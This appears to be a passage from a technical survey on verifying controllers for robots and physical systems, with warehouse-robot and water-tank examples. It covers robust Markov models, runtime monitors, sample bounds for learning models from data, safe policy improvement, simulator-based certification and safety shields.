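The researchers translated the controller into code and tested it in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the work cell that can also exchange data with the real equipment. In each of 100 tests, a simulated operator reached across the bench and then walked to the welder, pausing for random lengths of time. The tests covered every stage of the controller's response to the three hazards it handles. All the recorded runs met the requirements the researchers had selected, and the tests took less than two hours in total.

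The 100 test runs without a failure are decent evidence that the code does what the abstract controller does, but they provide no evidence for the guessed probabilities, because the researchers scripted the operator's path. Even if the runs had been a fair sample of real work, they would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

Another test deliberately broke the model's assumption that there is only one operator. One operator reached across the bench while a second walked to the welder. The controller responded to the first but not to the second, who stood next to the active welder without any warning. The modellers had written two rules by which each of these hazards excludes the other, because a single operator cannot be in both places. Gleirscher and colleagues note that an extended risk assessment would normally identify this case, and that the case was not relevant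 to this process.

The test found the problem because somebody thought of a second operator. A digital twin can reveal errors in code and timing, but its designers, like the modellers, have to decide which events to include, and they may leave out the same ones. At the time of publication, the researchers had not yet tested the controller in the physical cell.

### Five kinds of model error

A model can be wrong in at least five ways, and a robust guarantee covers some of them better than others. The examples below use the interval version of the warehouse model, in which the short corridor's collision probability is between 0.04 and 0.06.

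| Error | Example | Does the robust guarantee still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | The collision probability is 0.055, not 0.05 | Yes, because 0.055 is within the range |
| Wrong dependence between events | A pallet that sent the robot back once will send it back again | Only if the probabilities stay within their ranges even after the first return |
| Missing variable | The collision probability depends on the time of day | Only if the range covers every time of day |
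| Missing event | The robot gets stuck in the short corridor | No |
| Change over time | The floor becomes smoother as it wears | Only while the probabilities stay within their ranges |

The same test applies to every row. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) calls a real process consistent with a robust model if, after every history that can occur, the true probabilities for the next step lie in the model's uncertainty set. These probabilities may change from one step to the next and may depend on anything that happened before. An interval model can therefore cover such changes as well as wrong numbers, as long as the intervals are wide enough to contain the true probabilities at every step, not just their average.

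Suppose forklift traffic at shift change raises the short corridor's collision probability to 0.10. The true success rate during shift change is then 0.90, below the 0.94 that robust value iteration proved. If one trip in ten takes place at shift change and the collision probability is otherwise 0.05, the average over all trips is 0.055. An engineer who estimates one probability from a month of records will get a number within the range of 0.04 to 0.06, and won't see from it that the proof is wrong every day at shift change.

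Leaving the time of day out of the model also forces the robot to behave the same way at every hour. If the modeller added it as a variable, the robot could wait at the start until the traffic had passed. Waiting would not violate the warehouse specification, which sets no deadline.

### How small errors add up

A small error in each step can become a large one over a long task. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's probability for any group of next states is off by at most ε. Let P and V be the true transition probabilities and the true probability of success under some fixed controller, and let P̂ and V̂ be the same quantities in the model. With one more step to go, the difference between the true and the modelled success probability is

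Σ P · V − Σ P̂ · V̂ = Σ P · (V − V̂) + Σ (P − P̂) · V̂

The first sum on the right is a weighted average of the errors that were already there with one step fewer, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The second sum is at most ε, because V̂ always lies between 0 and 1. Each step therefore adds at most ε. With no steps left there is no error, so after H steps

|V − V̂| ≤ H · ε

Suppose the robot's route has 50 sections, and the model gives each a collision probability of 0.001 when the true value is 0.002. Then ε is 0.001, and the bound on the error is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05. The model predicts success with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.951, while the true probability is 0.998⁵⁰, or about 0.905. The error of 0.046 is close to the bound. If ε were 0.02 over the same 50 steps, the bound would be 1, which is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

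For tasks that may end early, the robot's average number of steps can replace H. A robot that always takes the long corridor makes 1.39 trips on average. Moving 0.04 from the dock to a collision should lower its success by about 1.39 × 0.04 = 0.056, which matches the earlier drop from 0.972 to 0.917 up to rounding.

The bound treats every controller alike, but synthesis picks the one with the best predicted result, which is often one for which the model is too optimistic. Suppose ten routes all have a true success probability of 0.93, and the estimates are off by up to 0.02 in either direction. The program will choose the route with the highest estimate, which is probably close to 0.95. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes both accumulating errors and a preference for actions with over-optimistic predictions in models learned from data. The second problem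 applies equally to an expert's estimates. Robust value iteration corrects for it by using the worst probabilities in the set for every route, provided that the set contains the true ones.

### When the uncertainty set becomes too wide

The owner can respond to all these errors by widening the intervals, but then there may be no controller guaranteed to meet the requirement. If the owner raises the upper limit for collisions in the short corridor to 0.10, the model covers shift change, but the short corridor then guarantees only 0.90. The long corridor becomes the best choice at 0.909, which is also below the required 0.93.

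A controller's guarantee is its worst result over all models in the set, so adding models can never improve it. If the set grows until it allows any probabilities at all, a collision could be certain on every route, so every guarantee is 0.

Long tasks reach this point sooner. If the only route has 50 sections and the robot must get through with probability 0.93, the collision probability per section can be at most about 0.00145. To show this with 95% confidence from experience, the owner would need roughly 2,000 collision-free passages through a section. If the sections differ and the owner can't pool their data, each section would need that many.

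When the program finds no controller, the owner can accept a lower requirement or take more measurements. Adding a variable sometimes works better than either. With a clock in the model, the short corridor could have a range of 0.04 to 0.06 for most of the day and a higher range for shift change, so the wide range no longer applies all day. This requires someone to find out about the forklifts, and it adds states to the model.

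### Checking the model during operation

If nobody can be sure in advance that the model is right, the system can check the model against reality while running. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) gives a way to do this for hybrid systems, the kind of model the ACAS X verifiers used. A ModelPlex monitor takes two successive measurements of the system and checks whether any run of the verified model leads from the first to the second. If one does, the safety proof applies to what just happened, and if none does, the monitor triggers a fallback action, such as an emergency stop.

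Mitsch and Platzer's example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller chooses an inflow f at least once every ε seconds (this ε is a time, not an error). If x is the current level and m is the maximum, the model permits any choice with

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

where a negative f drains the tank. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, contains 9, and the controller runs every 2 seconds. The highest permitted inflow is 0.5 litres per second. If the controller asks for 0.8, the monitor can reject the choice before any water flows. This part of the check needs no knowledge of how the controller works. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives a similar condition for a simple car, as a step towards checking controllers that are neural networks.

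The other part of the check tests the physics. The model predicts that the level after t seconds will be x + f · t. If the sensor reading differs, a valve may be leaking, the sensor may be faulty, or the equation may be wrong.

The theorem prover KeYmaera X derives these conditions from the model and proves them correct before the system starts. Checking them during operation takes only simple arithmetic on measured values.

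Detection may still come too late. Suppose the controller chooses the permitted 0.5 litres per second, but a faulty valve lets in 0.65. Two seconds later the sensor shows 10.3 litres. The monitor correctly detects that no run of the model explains this, but the tank has already overflowed. If the tank had contained only 8 litres, the same fault would have raised the level to 9.3 instead of 9, leaving enough room to start draining. According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), the system could recover, in the model, if the fallback acted at the start of the violation. But the monitor detects a violation of the physics by its effects, which come later.

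Designers can leave a safety margin if they know how far reality can depart from the model. If the true inflow is always within 0.2 litres per second of the chosen inflow, limiting the choice to 0.3 keeps the tank from overflowing before the next measurement. Mitsch and Platzer state that safety guarantees are impossible without some such limit, and that the fallback is then only a best effort. This is because the fallback was verified in the model, which the monitor has just shown to be wrong.

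The model also has to allow for some error, because measurements from real sensors never match the equation exactly. A small allowance leads to false alarms, while a large one lets a slow leak go unnoticed for longer.

### Monitoring probabilities

ModelPlex checks whether a step is possible under the model, which is of limited use when the model has probabilities. The warehouse model allows for a collision in the short corridor, so a single collision there doesn't show that the model is wrong. Only an outcome that the model doesn't include, such as a robot stuck behind a pallet, can show this immediately, and a sensor must be able to recognise it.

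For everything else, Kurečka and colleagues use a betting game. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of money and bets on each outcome. The payoffs must be fair, meaning the bettor can't expect to gain under any probabilities in the uncertainty set. If the model is right, the bettor will probably never become rich, so the monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches 1/α. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20 units.

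In the short corridor, a fair bet could multiply the money by 0.10/0.06, or about 1.67, after a collision and by 0.90/0.94, or about 0.96, after a safe trip. This is the fastest-growing bet if the true collision probability is 0.10. Even so, the money takes about 250 trips at shift change to reach 20 units, with about 25 collisions along the way. A human supervisor would surely have stepped in long before then. Such a monitor makes more sense for frequent, harmless events, like delays or wheel slip, that may give early warning of something worse.

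The monitor's records matter as much as its betting strategy. A monitor that bets the same way on every trip of the day has no advantage, because the average collision probability, 0.055, lies within the model's range. To gain an advantage, it needs to take the time of day into account. Kurečka and colleagues use an example with a similar problem, a robot on a line whose model gives every move a success probability between 0.65 and 0.85. Wind raises the true probability to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left. A robot that moves equally often in both directions succeeds 75% of the time overall, which is the middle of the range.

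*Alignment Monitoring* (2025) instead keeps a running score of how well the model predicts what happens, and makes no assumptions about the environment. Kurečka and colleagues show that a monitor based on such scores can miss systematic errors unrelated to the probabilities the model predicts. Their own monitors can use extra information, such as the robot's position, but someone must first suspect that the position or the time of day might matter. In tests on 925 problems, these monitors detected errors faster than existing ones and missed fewer of them.

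### What is a proof about a model worth?

A common objection to this field is that proofs about models reveal little about reality. Researchers in the field accept the premise. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) warns that a safety proof covers the physical system only as far as the model is adequate, and Mitsch and Platzer write that otherwise "all bets are off". The objection applies more strongly to the Guaranteed Safe AI proposals, which would extend such proofs to AI systems acting in the world at large, than to proofs about a water tank.

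The usual reply is that a formal model makes its assumptions explicit, so people can inspect, test and monitor them. The York case supports this. The modellers had written the assumption of a single operator into two rules, and a simple test showed what happens when that assumption fails. A controller without a formal model also depends on assumptions, but they are harder to find. Wang and colleagues compare simulators in a similar way. A simulator built from physics can come with stated conditions for its validity, whereas the validity of one learned from data depends on the data and on how well the simulator generalises.

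Proofs can also reduce the number of things that might go wrong. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended a safety proof from the model down to the program that runs on the robot, and tried the method on ordinary robot hardware. The remaining question was whether the model of the physical environment was accurate, and verified monitors checked this during operation. This approach narrows the objection to a question that engineers can investigate, but doesn't answer it.

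The reply is convincing for assumptions that somebody wrote down, but much weaker for omissions. A model's list of events implies that nothing else can happen, but the warehouse table has no line about forklifts for a reviewer to question. The forklift drivers could have supplied that line if anybody had asked them.

An omission also matters more when the claimed guarantee is stronger. Suppose a proof limits the probability of failure to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something that causes a failure. The overall probability of failure could then be about 1%, and a tighter proof would not reduce it. For a warehouse robot that may fail on 7% of its trips, the same 1% chance matters much less.

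## Learning the model from data

The probabilities in the York work cell were mostly guesses. A program can instead estimate them from records of what a system has done, but a modeller still has to decide what counts as a state and find a safe way to collect the records.

### From recorded trips to intervals

Suppose the warehouse robot has made 1,000 trips through each corridor, and the results happen to match the original table. In the long corridor it docked 700 times, returned to the start 280 times and collided 20 times. The program divides each count by the number of trips, which gives 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, and adds a margin of ε on either side of each estimate.

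Hoeffding's inequality tells us how large the margin must be. The probability that an estimate from n independent trips is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a permitted error rate δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The two corridors have five uncertain probabilities between them. To be 95% confident that all five intervals are right, the owner can allow each a 1% chance of being wrong, because the chance that at least one is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the five chances. With δ = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the margin is 0.051. In the long corridor, the probability of docking then lies between 0.649 and 0.751, and the probability of a collision between 0 and 0.071.

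These intervals form an interval MDP, which robust value iteration solves as before. The guaranteed success probability is 0.899 for the short corridor and 0.901 for the long one. The true probabilities both meet the requirement of 0.93, but 1,000 trips through each corridor are too few to prove it. If the proportions stayed the same, about 2,900 trips through the long corridor would be enough, and the robot would collide on about 58 of them.

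Researchers call this kind of guarantee probably approximately correct, or PAC. It contains two probabilities. The 95% refers to the data, meaning an owner who repeated the whole exercise many times would get a wrong interval in at most 5% of the repetitions. If the intervals are right, the 0.93 holds for the robot.

The formula also requires independent trips. If a pallet blocks the corridor for 20 trips in a row, the program counts 20 samples, but they contain little more information than one.

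### How many samples a model needs

Estimating one probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 26,500 samples. Estimating a million probabilities this precisely, with 99% confidence in all of them at once, takes about 95,600 samples each if they share the error allowance equally. The allowed probability of error for each estimate, δ, is then one in a hundred million. This is a million times smaller than for a single estimate, but the number of samples, n, is only 3.6 times larger because it depends on the logarithm of δ. Reducing the margin from 0.01 to 0.001 has a much larger effect, multiplying n by a hundred.

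Each trip through a corridor helps estimate the probabilities of all that corridor's outcomes. A model with a million probabilities might have 200,000 state-action pairs with five outcomes each, and it would need about 19 billion recorded transitions, or about 95,000 per pair. A robot that records one transition per second would take about 600 years, even if it visited every pair equally often. Learning a large model this way is realistic only if many machines share their data or many states share the same probabilities.

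Other formulas give other kinds of uncertainty set. Weissman's bound, which Suilen and colleagues mention in their 2024 survey, produces an L1 set.

### Why rare accidents are the hardest part

A margin of 0.01 is too wide to be useful for an accident that happens on one trip in 10,000. By Hoeffding's formula, estimating such a probability to within half its value, at 99% confidence, takes about a billion trips. The formula ignores that the counts of rare events vary less, and a calculation that includes this needs only about 265,000 trips. Those trips would still include about 27 accidents, and no formula can avoid this, because the precision depends on the number of accidents in the data.

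An owner who only needs an upper limit has an easier task. If the robot makes 46,000 trips without an accident, the owner can be 99% confident that the probability of an accident on a trip is below one in 10,000. However, a robot with half the permitted accident rate would get through 46,000 trips without an accident only one time in ten, so the owner of an acceptable robot will usually have to keep testing.

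For long tasks, the choice of formula for bounding the collision probability matters a great deal. Suppose a route has 50 sections, and the robot has passed through each one 26,500 times without a collision. At 99% confidence for all the sections together, Hoeffding's margin gives an upper bound of 0.013 on the collision probability per section, which guarantees a probability of only 0.51 of completing the route without a collision. An exact calculation for zero observed collisions lowers the bound to 0.0003 per section and raises the guaranteed probability to 0.98.

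Rare accidents also affect the result disproportionately. Robust value iteration assigns the worst outcome as much probability as its interval permits, so the guarantee depends heavily on the probability of an accident, which is the hardest number to estimate. Accidents tend to happen in unusual situations, for which the program has the fewest samples, and the most direct way to collect more is to let more accidents happen.

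### Updating the intervals as data arrive

The owner doesn't have to choose the number of trips in advance. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop that the owner can stop at any time. The program starts with an interval from 0.0001 to 0.9999 for every uncertain probability, then computes a robust controller and its guarantee. If the guarantee is too low, the program sends the system out to collect more data, updates the intervals and computes a new controller.

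While exploring, the system follows an optimistic controller, computed from the most favorable probabilities in each interval. Untried actions look almost perfect under these probabilities, so the system soon tries them. It explores only on the way to the goal, where better estimates can improve the result.

The program can compute the intervals with Hoeffding's inequality or with a faster rule. If k of n new trips had a certain outcome, the faster rule moves each end of that outcome's interval to

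new end = (m · old end + k) / (m + n)

The old endpoint counts as if it came from m earlier trips. The program keeps two values of m, initially 5 and 10, and adds n to both after each update. It uses the larger value when the new data fit the current intervals and the smaller when they conflict, so conflicting data have more influence.

After 1,000 trips through the long corridor, this rule puts the probability of docking between 0.693 and 0.703. Hoeffding's interval is ten times as wide. But the typical sampling error for 1,000 trips is about 0.014, more than the width of the narrower interval, so the faster rule's interval will often miss the true value. Later data correct such mistakes, and if the system doesn't change, the intervals converge to the right probabilities. But this rule's intervals have no stated confidence, so an owner who needs a PAC guarantee has to use Hoeffding's.

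Suilen and colleagues tested both rules on six small problems, including a 100-state grid and a 300-state betting game. The faster rule found the best controller first in all six. One problem was a chain of 30 states in which the best action moves forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise returns to the start. Both rules needed about 100 runs to find the best controller there, while UCRL2, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also tracks uncertainty, needed about 100,000. Controllers computed from single estimates often performed worse than predicted, while those computed from intervals usually did at least as well as predicted.

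The experts still have to supply the states and all the possible transitions. Suilen and colleagues assume that the program is given which probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, so it can't learn that the robot might get stuck behind a pallet if the experts left out that transition. The experts also need a way to explore safely. A collision in a computer experiment does no damage, but a real warehouse robot that explores optimistically would go straight to the corridor it has the least data on. A shield could block the most dangerous actions during learning, but it needs its own safety model.

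### Improving on an existing controller

Safe policy improvement avoids exploration. It takes a controller already in use and a fixed set of data recorded while it ran, and computes a new controller that should be no worse. It first estimates an MDP from the data and builds an L1 uncertainty set around it that contains the true MDP with a chosen probability. It then searches for a controller that performs at least as well as the old one in every MDP in the set, and therefore in the true MDP if the set contains it. The theorems usually allow a small loss, so the new controller may be worse by up to ζ.

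The old controller may have used some actions too rarely for a reliable estimate. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) requires the new controller to choose such an action exactly as often as the old one did in the same state. Suppose the old controller took the short corridor 90% of the time and the long one 10%, and the record has too few trips through the long corridor. The new controller must also take the long corridor 10% of the time, so it takes the short one 90% of the time, as before. If there were a third corridor with plenty of data, the new controller could shift trips between that one and the short one.

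How many samples are enough? Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, derive the threshold

N = 32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ)

for each state-action pair. V is the largest possible value, γ is the discount factor, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, 4 actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95 and ζ = δ = 0.1, this comes to about 21 million samples per pair. An older bound requires about 100 million, because its proof allows for an action that might lead to any of the 100 states. Wienhöft and colleagues instead break each action into a series of yes-or-no questions. For the long corridor, the program would first ask whether the robot docked, and if not, whether it came back to the start. These questions appear only in the proof, so the algorithm itself doesn't change.

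A tighter version of the calculation still needs more than 10 million samples per pair. Wienhöft and colleagues call this infeasible, so they tune the threshold in their experiments. The theorem also holds for a low threshold, but then it permits a very large loss. With 1,000 samples per pair in the example above, the permitted loss is more than 12, although no controller can be worse than another by more than 2.

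The algorithms do much better in experiments than these bounds suggest. Wienhöft and colleagues tested them on three problems with up to 376 states, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. When they optimised for the estimated MDP without the copying rule, the worst runs did worse than the old controller at several data set sizes. The copying rule was more reliable. In a 25-state grid, their lower thresholds allowed it to start improving on the old controller with about half as much data. The 2017 paper reports a similar result for random MDPs where the old controller was already very good. In the worst 1% of runs, only the algorithms with the copying rule kept any loss within the amount the theorem permits.

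Experts supply this method with a finite list of states, a reward and an existing controller that is acceptable to run for a long time. The guarantee is relative to that controller, so if it crashes the robot on 5% of trips, the new controller may do so too.

### Learned states with an error bound

A robot that navigates by camera may never see exactly the same image twice, so it can't count transitions between images. A neural network can instead compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state. Other networks then predict the next latent state and the reward. Nobody has to list the states by hand, but the learned model only approximates the real system.

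Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, give a bound on the resulting error. The return is the total discounted reward of a run. For a new controller, the real return and the return predicted by the model differ by at most

T · (L_R/γ + K · L_P) / (1/D − γ)

T is the average length of a run under the old controller. L_R and L_P are the average errors in the predicted rewards and next latent states in the situations the old controller encounters. K limits how quickly values can change between nearby latent states. D is the largest factor by which the new controller raises the probability of any action, and it must be below 1/γ. With γ = 0.95, the new controller can therefore raise an action's probability by at most about 5%, for example from 0.10 to 0.105. With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 1%.

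The learned model has to be extremely accurate for this bound to be useful. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.95 and runs last 50 steps on average. If D is 1.02, K is 20 and both average errors are 0.001, the bound is about 35, which is useless because the return cannot exceed 20. The errors would have to be about 35 times smaller to bring the bound down to 1.

The limit on D guards against model errors in rarely visited situations. Delgrange and colleagues describe a system whose old controller almost never enters a certain region. The model predicts a reward of 20 there, although the real rewards are negative. This mistake hardly affects the average errors, because almost none of the data comes from that region. But the controller that performs best in the model goes straight there. A controller that may change its action probabilities only slightly can't make this switch in one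 update, and each update uses new data collected by the current controller.

A learned model can also merge situations that should stay separate. Delgrange and colleagues built a small maze with two branches, where moving up brings a large reward at the end of one branch and a large penalty at the end of the other. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned the same latent state for both ends. It had to treat them alike, so it always moved right and earned about 4.8. Their own algorithm, DeepSPI, learned separate latent states for the two ends and earned about 8.

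DeepSPI also scored better overall than PPO on 57 Atari games with added randomness. It removes the incentive for large changes to the controller but doesn't forbid them, so the theorem's condition may not hold in a given run. The scores are evidence that the method learns well, but we can infer little from them about how tight the error bound is. A variant that trained its controller on imagined runs in the learned model had a lower median score than the standard algorithms. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes to verify controllers in such models, and Delgrange later wrote that practical algorithms of this kind were still missing.

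Experts still supply the reward and an acceptable starting controller. They also need the smoothness limits on which K depends, but Delgrange and colleagues enforce these limits through the design of the prediction networks, so nobody has to derive them from the physics. Abrupt events such as collisions may be harder to predict with a smooth network.

### Certifying a controller in a simulator

With a simulator, a program can look for a controller without building an explicit MDP. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) does this for neural network controllers. In this method, a scenario is a starting state and a sequence of disturbances.

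1. The program picks a small set of scenarios.
2. It makes small random changes to the network, simulates the results, and moves the network's weights in the direction that worked better. It repeats this until the controller handles every scenario in the set.
3. It tests the controller on new random scenarios.
4. If the controller fails in any of them, the program adds those scenarios to the set and returns to step 2. If it passes them all, the program stops.

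The controller is then certified, with 99% confidence, to violate its requirements in at most 1% of scenarios. This takes 459 passes in a row, because a controller that fails in 1% of scenarios has less than a 1% chance of passing that many. Each time the program repeats the test, a bad controller has another chance to pass, so the 1% error allowance should cover all the attempts together. Curcio and colleagues report well over 1,000 consecutive passes. A controller that fails in 1% of scenarios would pass 1,000 in a row with a probability of only 0.00004, so the program could make about 200 attempts and keep the total chance of error below 1%.

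Here 1,000 runs are enough, while a learned MDP may need billions of samples, because the certificate covers only the failure rate of one finished controller, whereas an interval MDP covers every controller that could be computed from it, for any specification about its states. The certificate is also weaker than a barrier certificate, which has to hold at every state. Curcio and colleagues' certificate allows their simulated humanoid robot to fall in up to 1% of scenarios, although they write that the robot is guaranteed never to fall.

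They tested the method on standard simulated robots. For the humanoid, the certified minimum reward was 12,240, above the best average of 11,888 reported for the reinforcement learning algorithms they compared. For a four-legged robot, the certified minimum was 6,505, below the best competing average of 10,133. They also tested 25 publicly available controllers trained by other algorithms. Only six passed a similar test for safety alone, and many of those that failed had high average rewards.

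The certificates required a lot of computation. Training the humanoid took nearly 17 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or about 15 months on one. The reinforcement learning algorithms took 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics card.

Experts have to supply the simulator, the safety limits, and the probability distributions of the starting states and disturbances. A simulator is itself a model, so a warehouse simulator without forklifts will never produce a forklift accident. More runs reduce the statistical error but not the difference between the simulator and the warehouse.

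By the earlier bound on accumulated errors, even a difference of 0.00001 in the probabilities at each step could add a percentage point to the failure rate over 1,000 steps. Curcio and colleagues repeated their experiments with random errors of about 1% in the sensors and motors. The program still found controllers that passed, though the humanoid's certified reward fell to 10,978. Passing these tests makes a successful transfer to a real robot more plausible, but the researchers leave testing it to future work.

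### When the controller or the environment changes

A new controller can invalidate a guarantee even if the warehouse stays the same. The certificate from SMC-ES applies to one controller, so an engineer who adjusts the controller's network after delivery has to test it again. The bound for latent models allows small changes, because it accounts for how much more often the new controller chooses each action than the old one did.

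An interval MDP's estimates for the short corridor should hold however often a controller uses the corridor, but only if the states contain everything that affects the outcome. In the shift-change example, the model had no clock, and the true collision probability was 0.10 at shift change and 0.05 otherwise. Suppose the old controller made only 1% of its trips through the corridor at shift change, so its recorded collision rate is 0.0505. If the new controller makes half of its trips at shift change, its collision rate will be 0.075, which is outside an interval of 0.01 on either side of 0.0505. Collecting more data with the old controller would only narrow the interval around 0.0505.

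Hoeffding's inequality assumes that every sample comes from the same fixed distribution, but the environment can also change. Suilen, Parker and colleagues tested the effect of such a change by swapping the effects of the actions in the 30-state chain partway through learning. They left out the PAC intervals because such guarantees "lose all meaning" when the distribution changes. Their faster rule was the only method that found the best controller both before and after the swap. For it to do so, they had to limit how much weight the old data could gain and make the system sometimes try actions that looked bad.

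Limiting the weight of old data helps the program adapt, but it throws away evidence that a PAC guarantee would need. If the forklifts get a new route, a year of trips without an accident on the old one is no longer strong evidence about the corridor they now use, so the owner has to start counting accident-free trips again.

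## Verifying a small safety model around a learned controller

A shield is a verified component between a neural controller and the machine that lets through only actions with an acceptable risk. The proof concerns the shield and a model of the hazards, so it holds for any controller, even one that has just started learning and acts almost at random. An engineer can therefore retrain the controller without certifying its safety again. An expert models only what matters for safety, and the controller learns the rest of the task from rewards.

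*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted this idea to reinforcement learning. Its running example is a 100-litre hot water tank. The learner opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy, but nobody knows how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The safety rules are much simpler. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off 0 to 1. The shield's model contains these facts and leaves out the heater.

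### Computing the safe actions

The shield comes from a safety game in which the environment sets the inflow and outflow within their limits. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has a strategy that avoids failure forever, whatever the environment does. This definition leads to an algorithm that works by elimination.

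1. Start with all states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. For the tank, these are the states with a level between 1 and 99 litres.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead out of the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.
4. In each remaining state, allow exactly those actions that stay in the set whatever the environment does.

If the valve has to stay open for one more second, the level could rise by 2 litres, so the algorithm removes all such states above 97 litres. On the next pass it removes the states above 95 litres in which the valve has to stay open for two more seconds. Opening the valve at more than 93 litres could then lead to a removed state, so the shield blocks it. By the same reasoning, the tank can lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again, so the shield doesn't let the valve close below 4 litres. The full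 game has 602 states, and computing the shield takes less than a second.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to, since every blocked action could lead to a failure in some environment that fits the model. However, if the real tank behaves in a way the model rules out, the algorithm counts the game as won, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. A shield built exactly this way allows every action from then on. A designer would do better to add a ModelPlex monitor, which would trigger an emergency action instead.

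### Before or after the choice

A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice. This kind also works with a finished controller that was designed without a shield.

When the shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the designer can punish the learner for proposing it or credit the proposal with the reward the replacement earned. With the second option, the learner may keep proposing unsafe actions forever, which does no harm as long as the shield corrects them. Punishment discourages such proposals but doesn't guarantee that they stop, so the shield has to stay in place after training under either option.

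The learner can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. In a grid world with a moving opponent, Alshiekh and colleagues compared several shielded learners. Only the one that submitted three ranked actions and received no punishment found the best route.

### A threshold on risk

A safety game would block both corridors of the original warehouse, however small their risk. A probabilistic shield uses an MDP instead and computes the lowest risk that is still achievable after each action:

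R(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · R(s′)

Here R(s′) is the lowest accident probability that any controller can achieve from state s′, and equals 1 if the accident has already happened. Value iteration computes these probabilities. The shield allows an action if R(s, a) is at most a threshold θ.

Suppose the robot has to keep trying until it docks or crashes. The short corridor has a risk of 0.05. The long corridor has a risk of 0.028, including the chance that the robot comes back and has to try again. With θ = 0.04, the shield blocks the short corridor, and with θ = 0.06, it allows both.

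If θ is below 0.028, no action passes. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) then allows only actions whose risk is close to the lowest available. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a relative threshold, which always leaves at least one action. With a setting of 1/2, for example, the shield allows actions with up to twice the lowest achievable risk, so if the safest behaviour has a 10% chance of an accident, the limit is 20%.

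### Why small risks add up

For example, suppose a robot patrolling a hall can drive fast at each step, with a collision probability of 0.01, or slowly, with no risk. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield allows the robot to drive fast, because the total risk would be only 0.01 if it drove slowly ever after. The calculation is the same at every later step, so the shield allows a learner to drive fast for 100 steps, even though the probability of a crash is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63.

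The calculation goes wrong because it assumes the safest possible behaviour after each action, and the learner doesn't behave that way. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that its shield ignores the risk already taken, which keeps the computation manageable.

A risk budget solves this problem. In the method of Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the controller starts with a budget equal to the highest acceptable probability of failure. For each action, it assigns a new budget y(s′) to every possible next state, and the shield checks that

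Σ P(s, a, s′) · y(s′) ≤ y

where y is the current budget. An accident always takes a budget of 1, and any other state needs at least the lowest achievable risk from there. If the patrol robot starts with 0.05 and drives fast, its budget falls to (0.05 − 0.01)/0.99, or about 0.040. After five fast steps only 0.001 is left, and the shield allows the robot to drive fast on the next step with a probability of at most about 10%. The total probability of a collision stays at or below 0.05, however long the patrol lasts.

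The controller can also spread its budget unevenly. Suppose a robot with a budget of 0.05 is equally likely to get an urgent delivery or an ordinary one. It can reserve 0.10 for the urgent case and nothing for the ordinary one, if it can handle the ordinary one without risk.

A shield that observes only the controller's actions can't check such a plan. If the robot takes a risk of 0.10 on an urgent delivery, that is acceptable only if it would have taken no risk on an ordinary one, which the shield can't observe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) reports that no probabilistic shield can combine the strongest form of safety with the strongest form of freedom for the controller. It offers two compromises: an optimistic shield, which accepts the controller's choices until the risk incurred so far exceeds a limit, and a pessimistic shield, which starts by overriding the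 controller and stops once the run has been safe enough. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do prove both safety and near-optimal freedom, probably because their controller has to declare in advance how it divides its risk budget.

*RECREG* (2026) tracks risk more simply. It keeps a safe backup controller and gives each step a small risk allowance. The learner may act only if the backup's probability of failure, were it to take over afterwards, would be below that step's allowance. The total risk is then less than the sum of the allowances, which is 0.05 for 50 steps with an allowance of 0.001 each. *ProSh* (2025) attaches a budget for expected future cost to each state and doesn't need a known model, but its budget conditions hold only approximately.

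### Shields for uncertain probabilities

The budget calculation above uses exact probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend it to uncertainty sets by requiring the inequality to hold for the worst-case probabilities in the set. If the probability of an urgent delivery is between 0.4 and 0.6, the robot can reserve at most 0.05/0.6, or about 0.083, for urgent deliveries.

They assume that somebody supplies the safety-relevant states, the specification and a simulator that can try any action in any state. Before training starts, a program uses this simulator to learn the probability intervals, with 95% confidence that all of them are correct. The shield then stays fixed while the controller learns the task.

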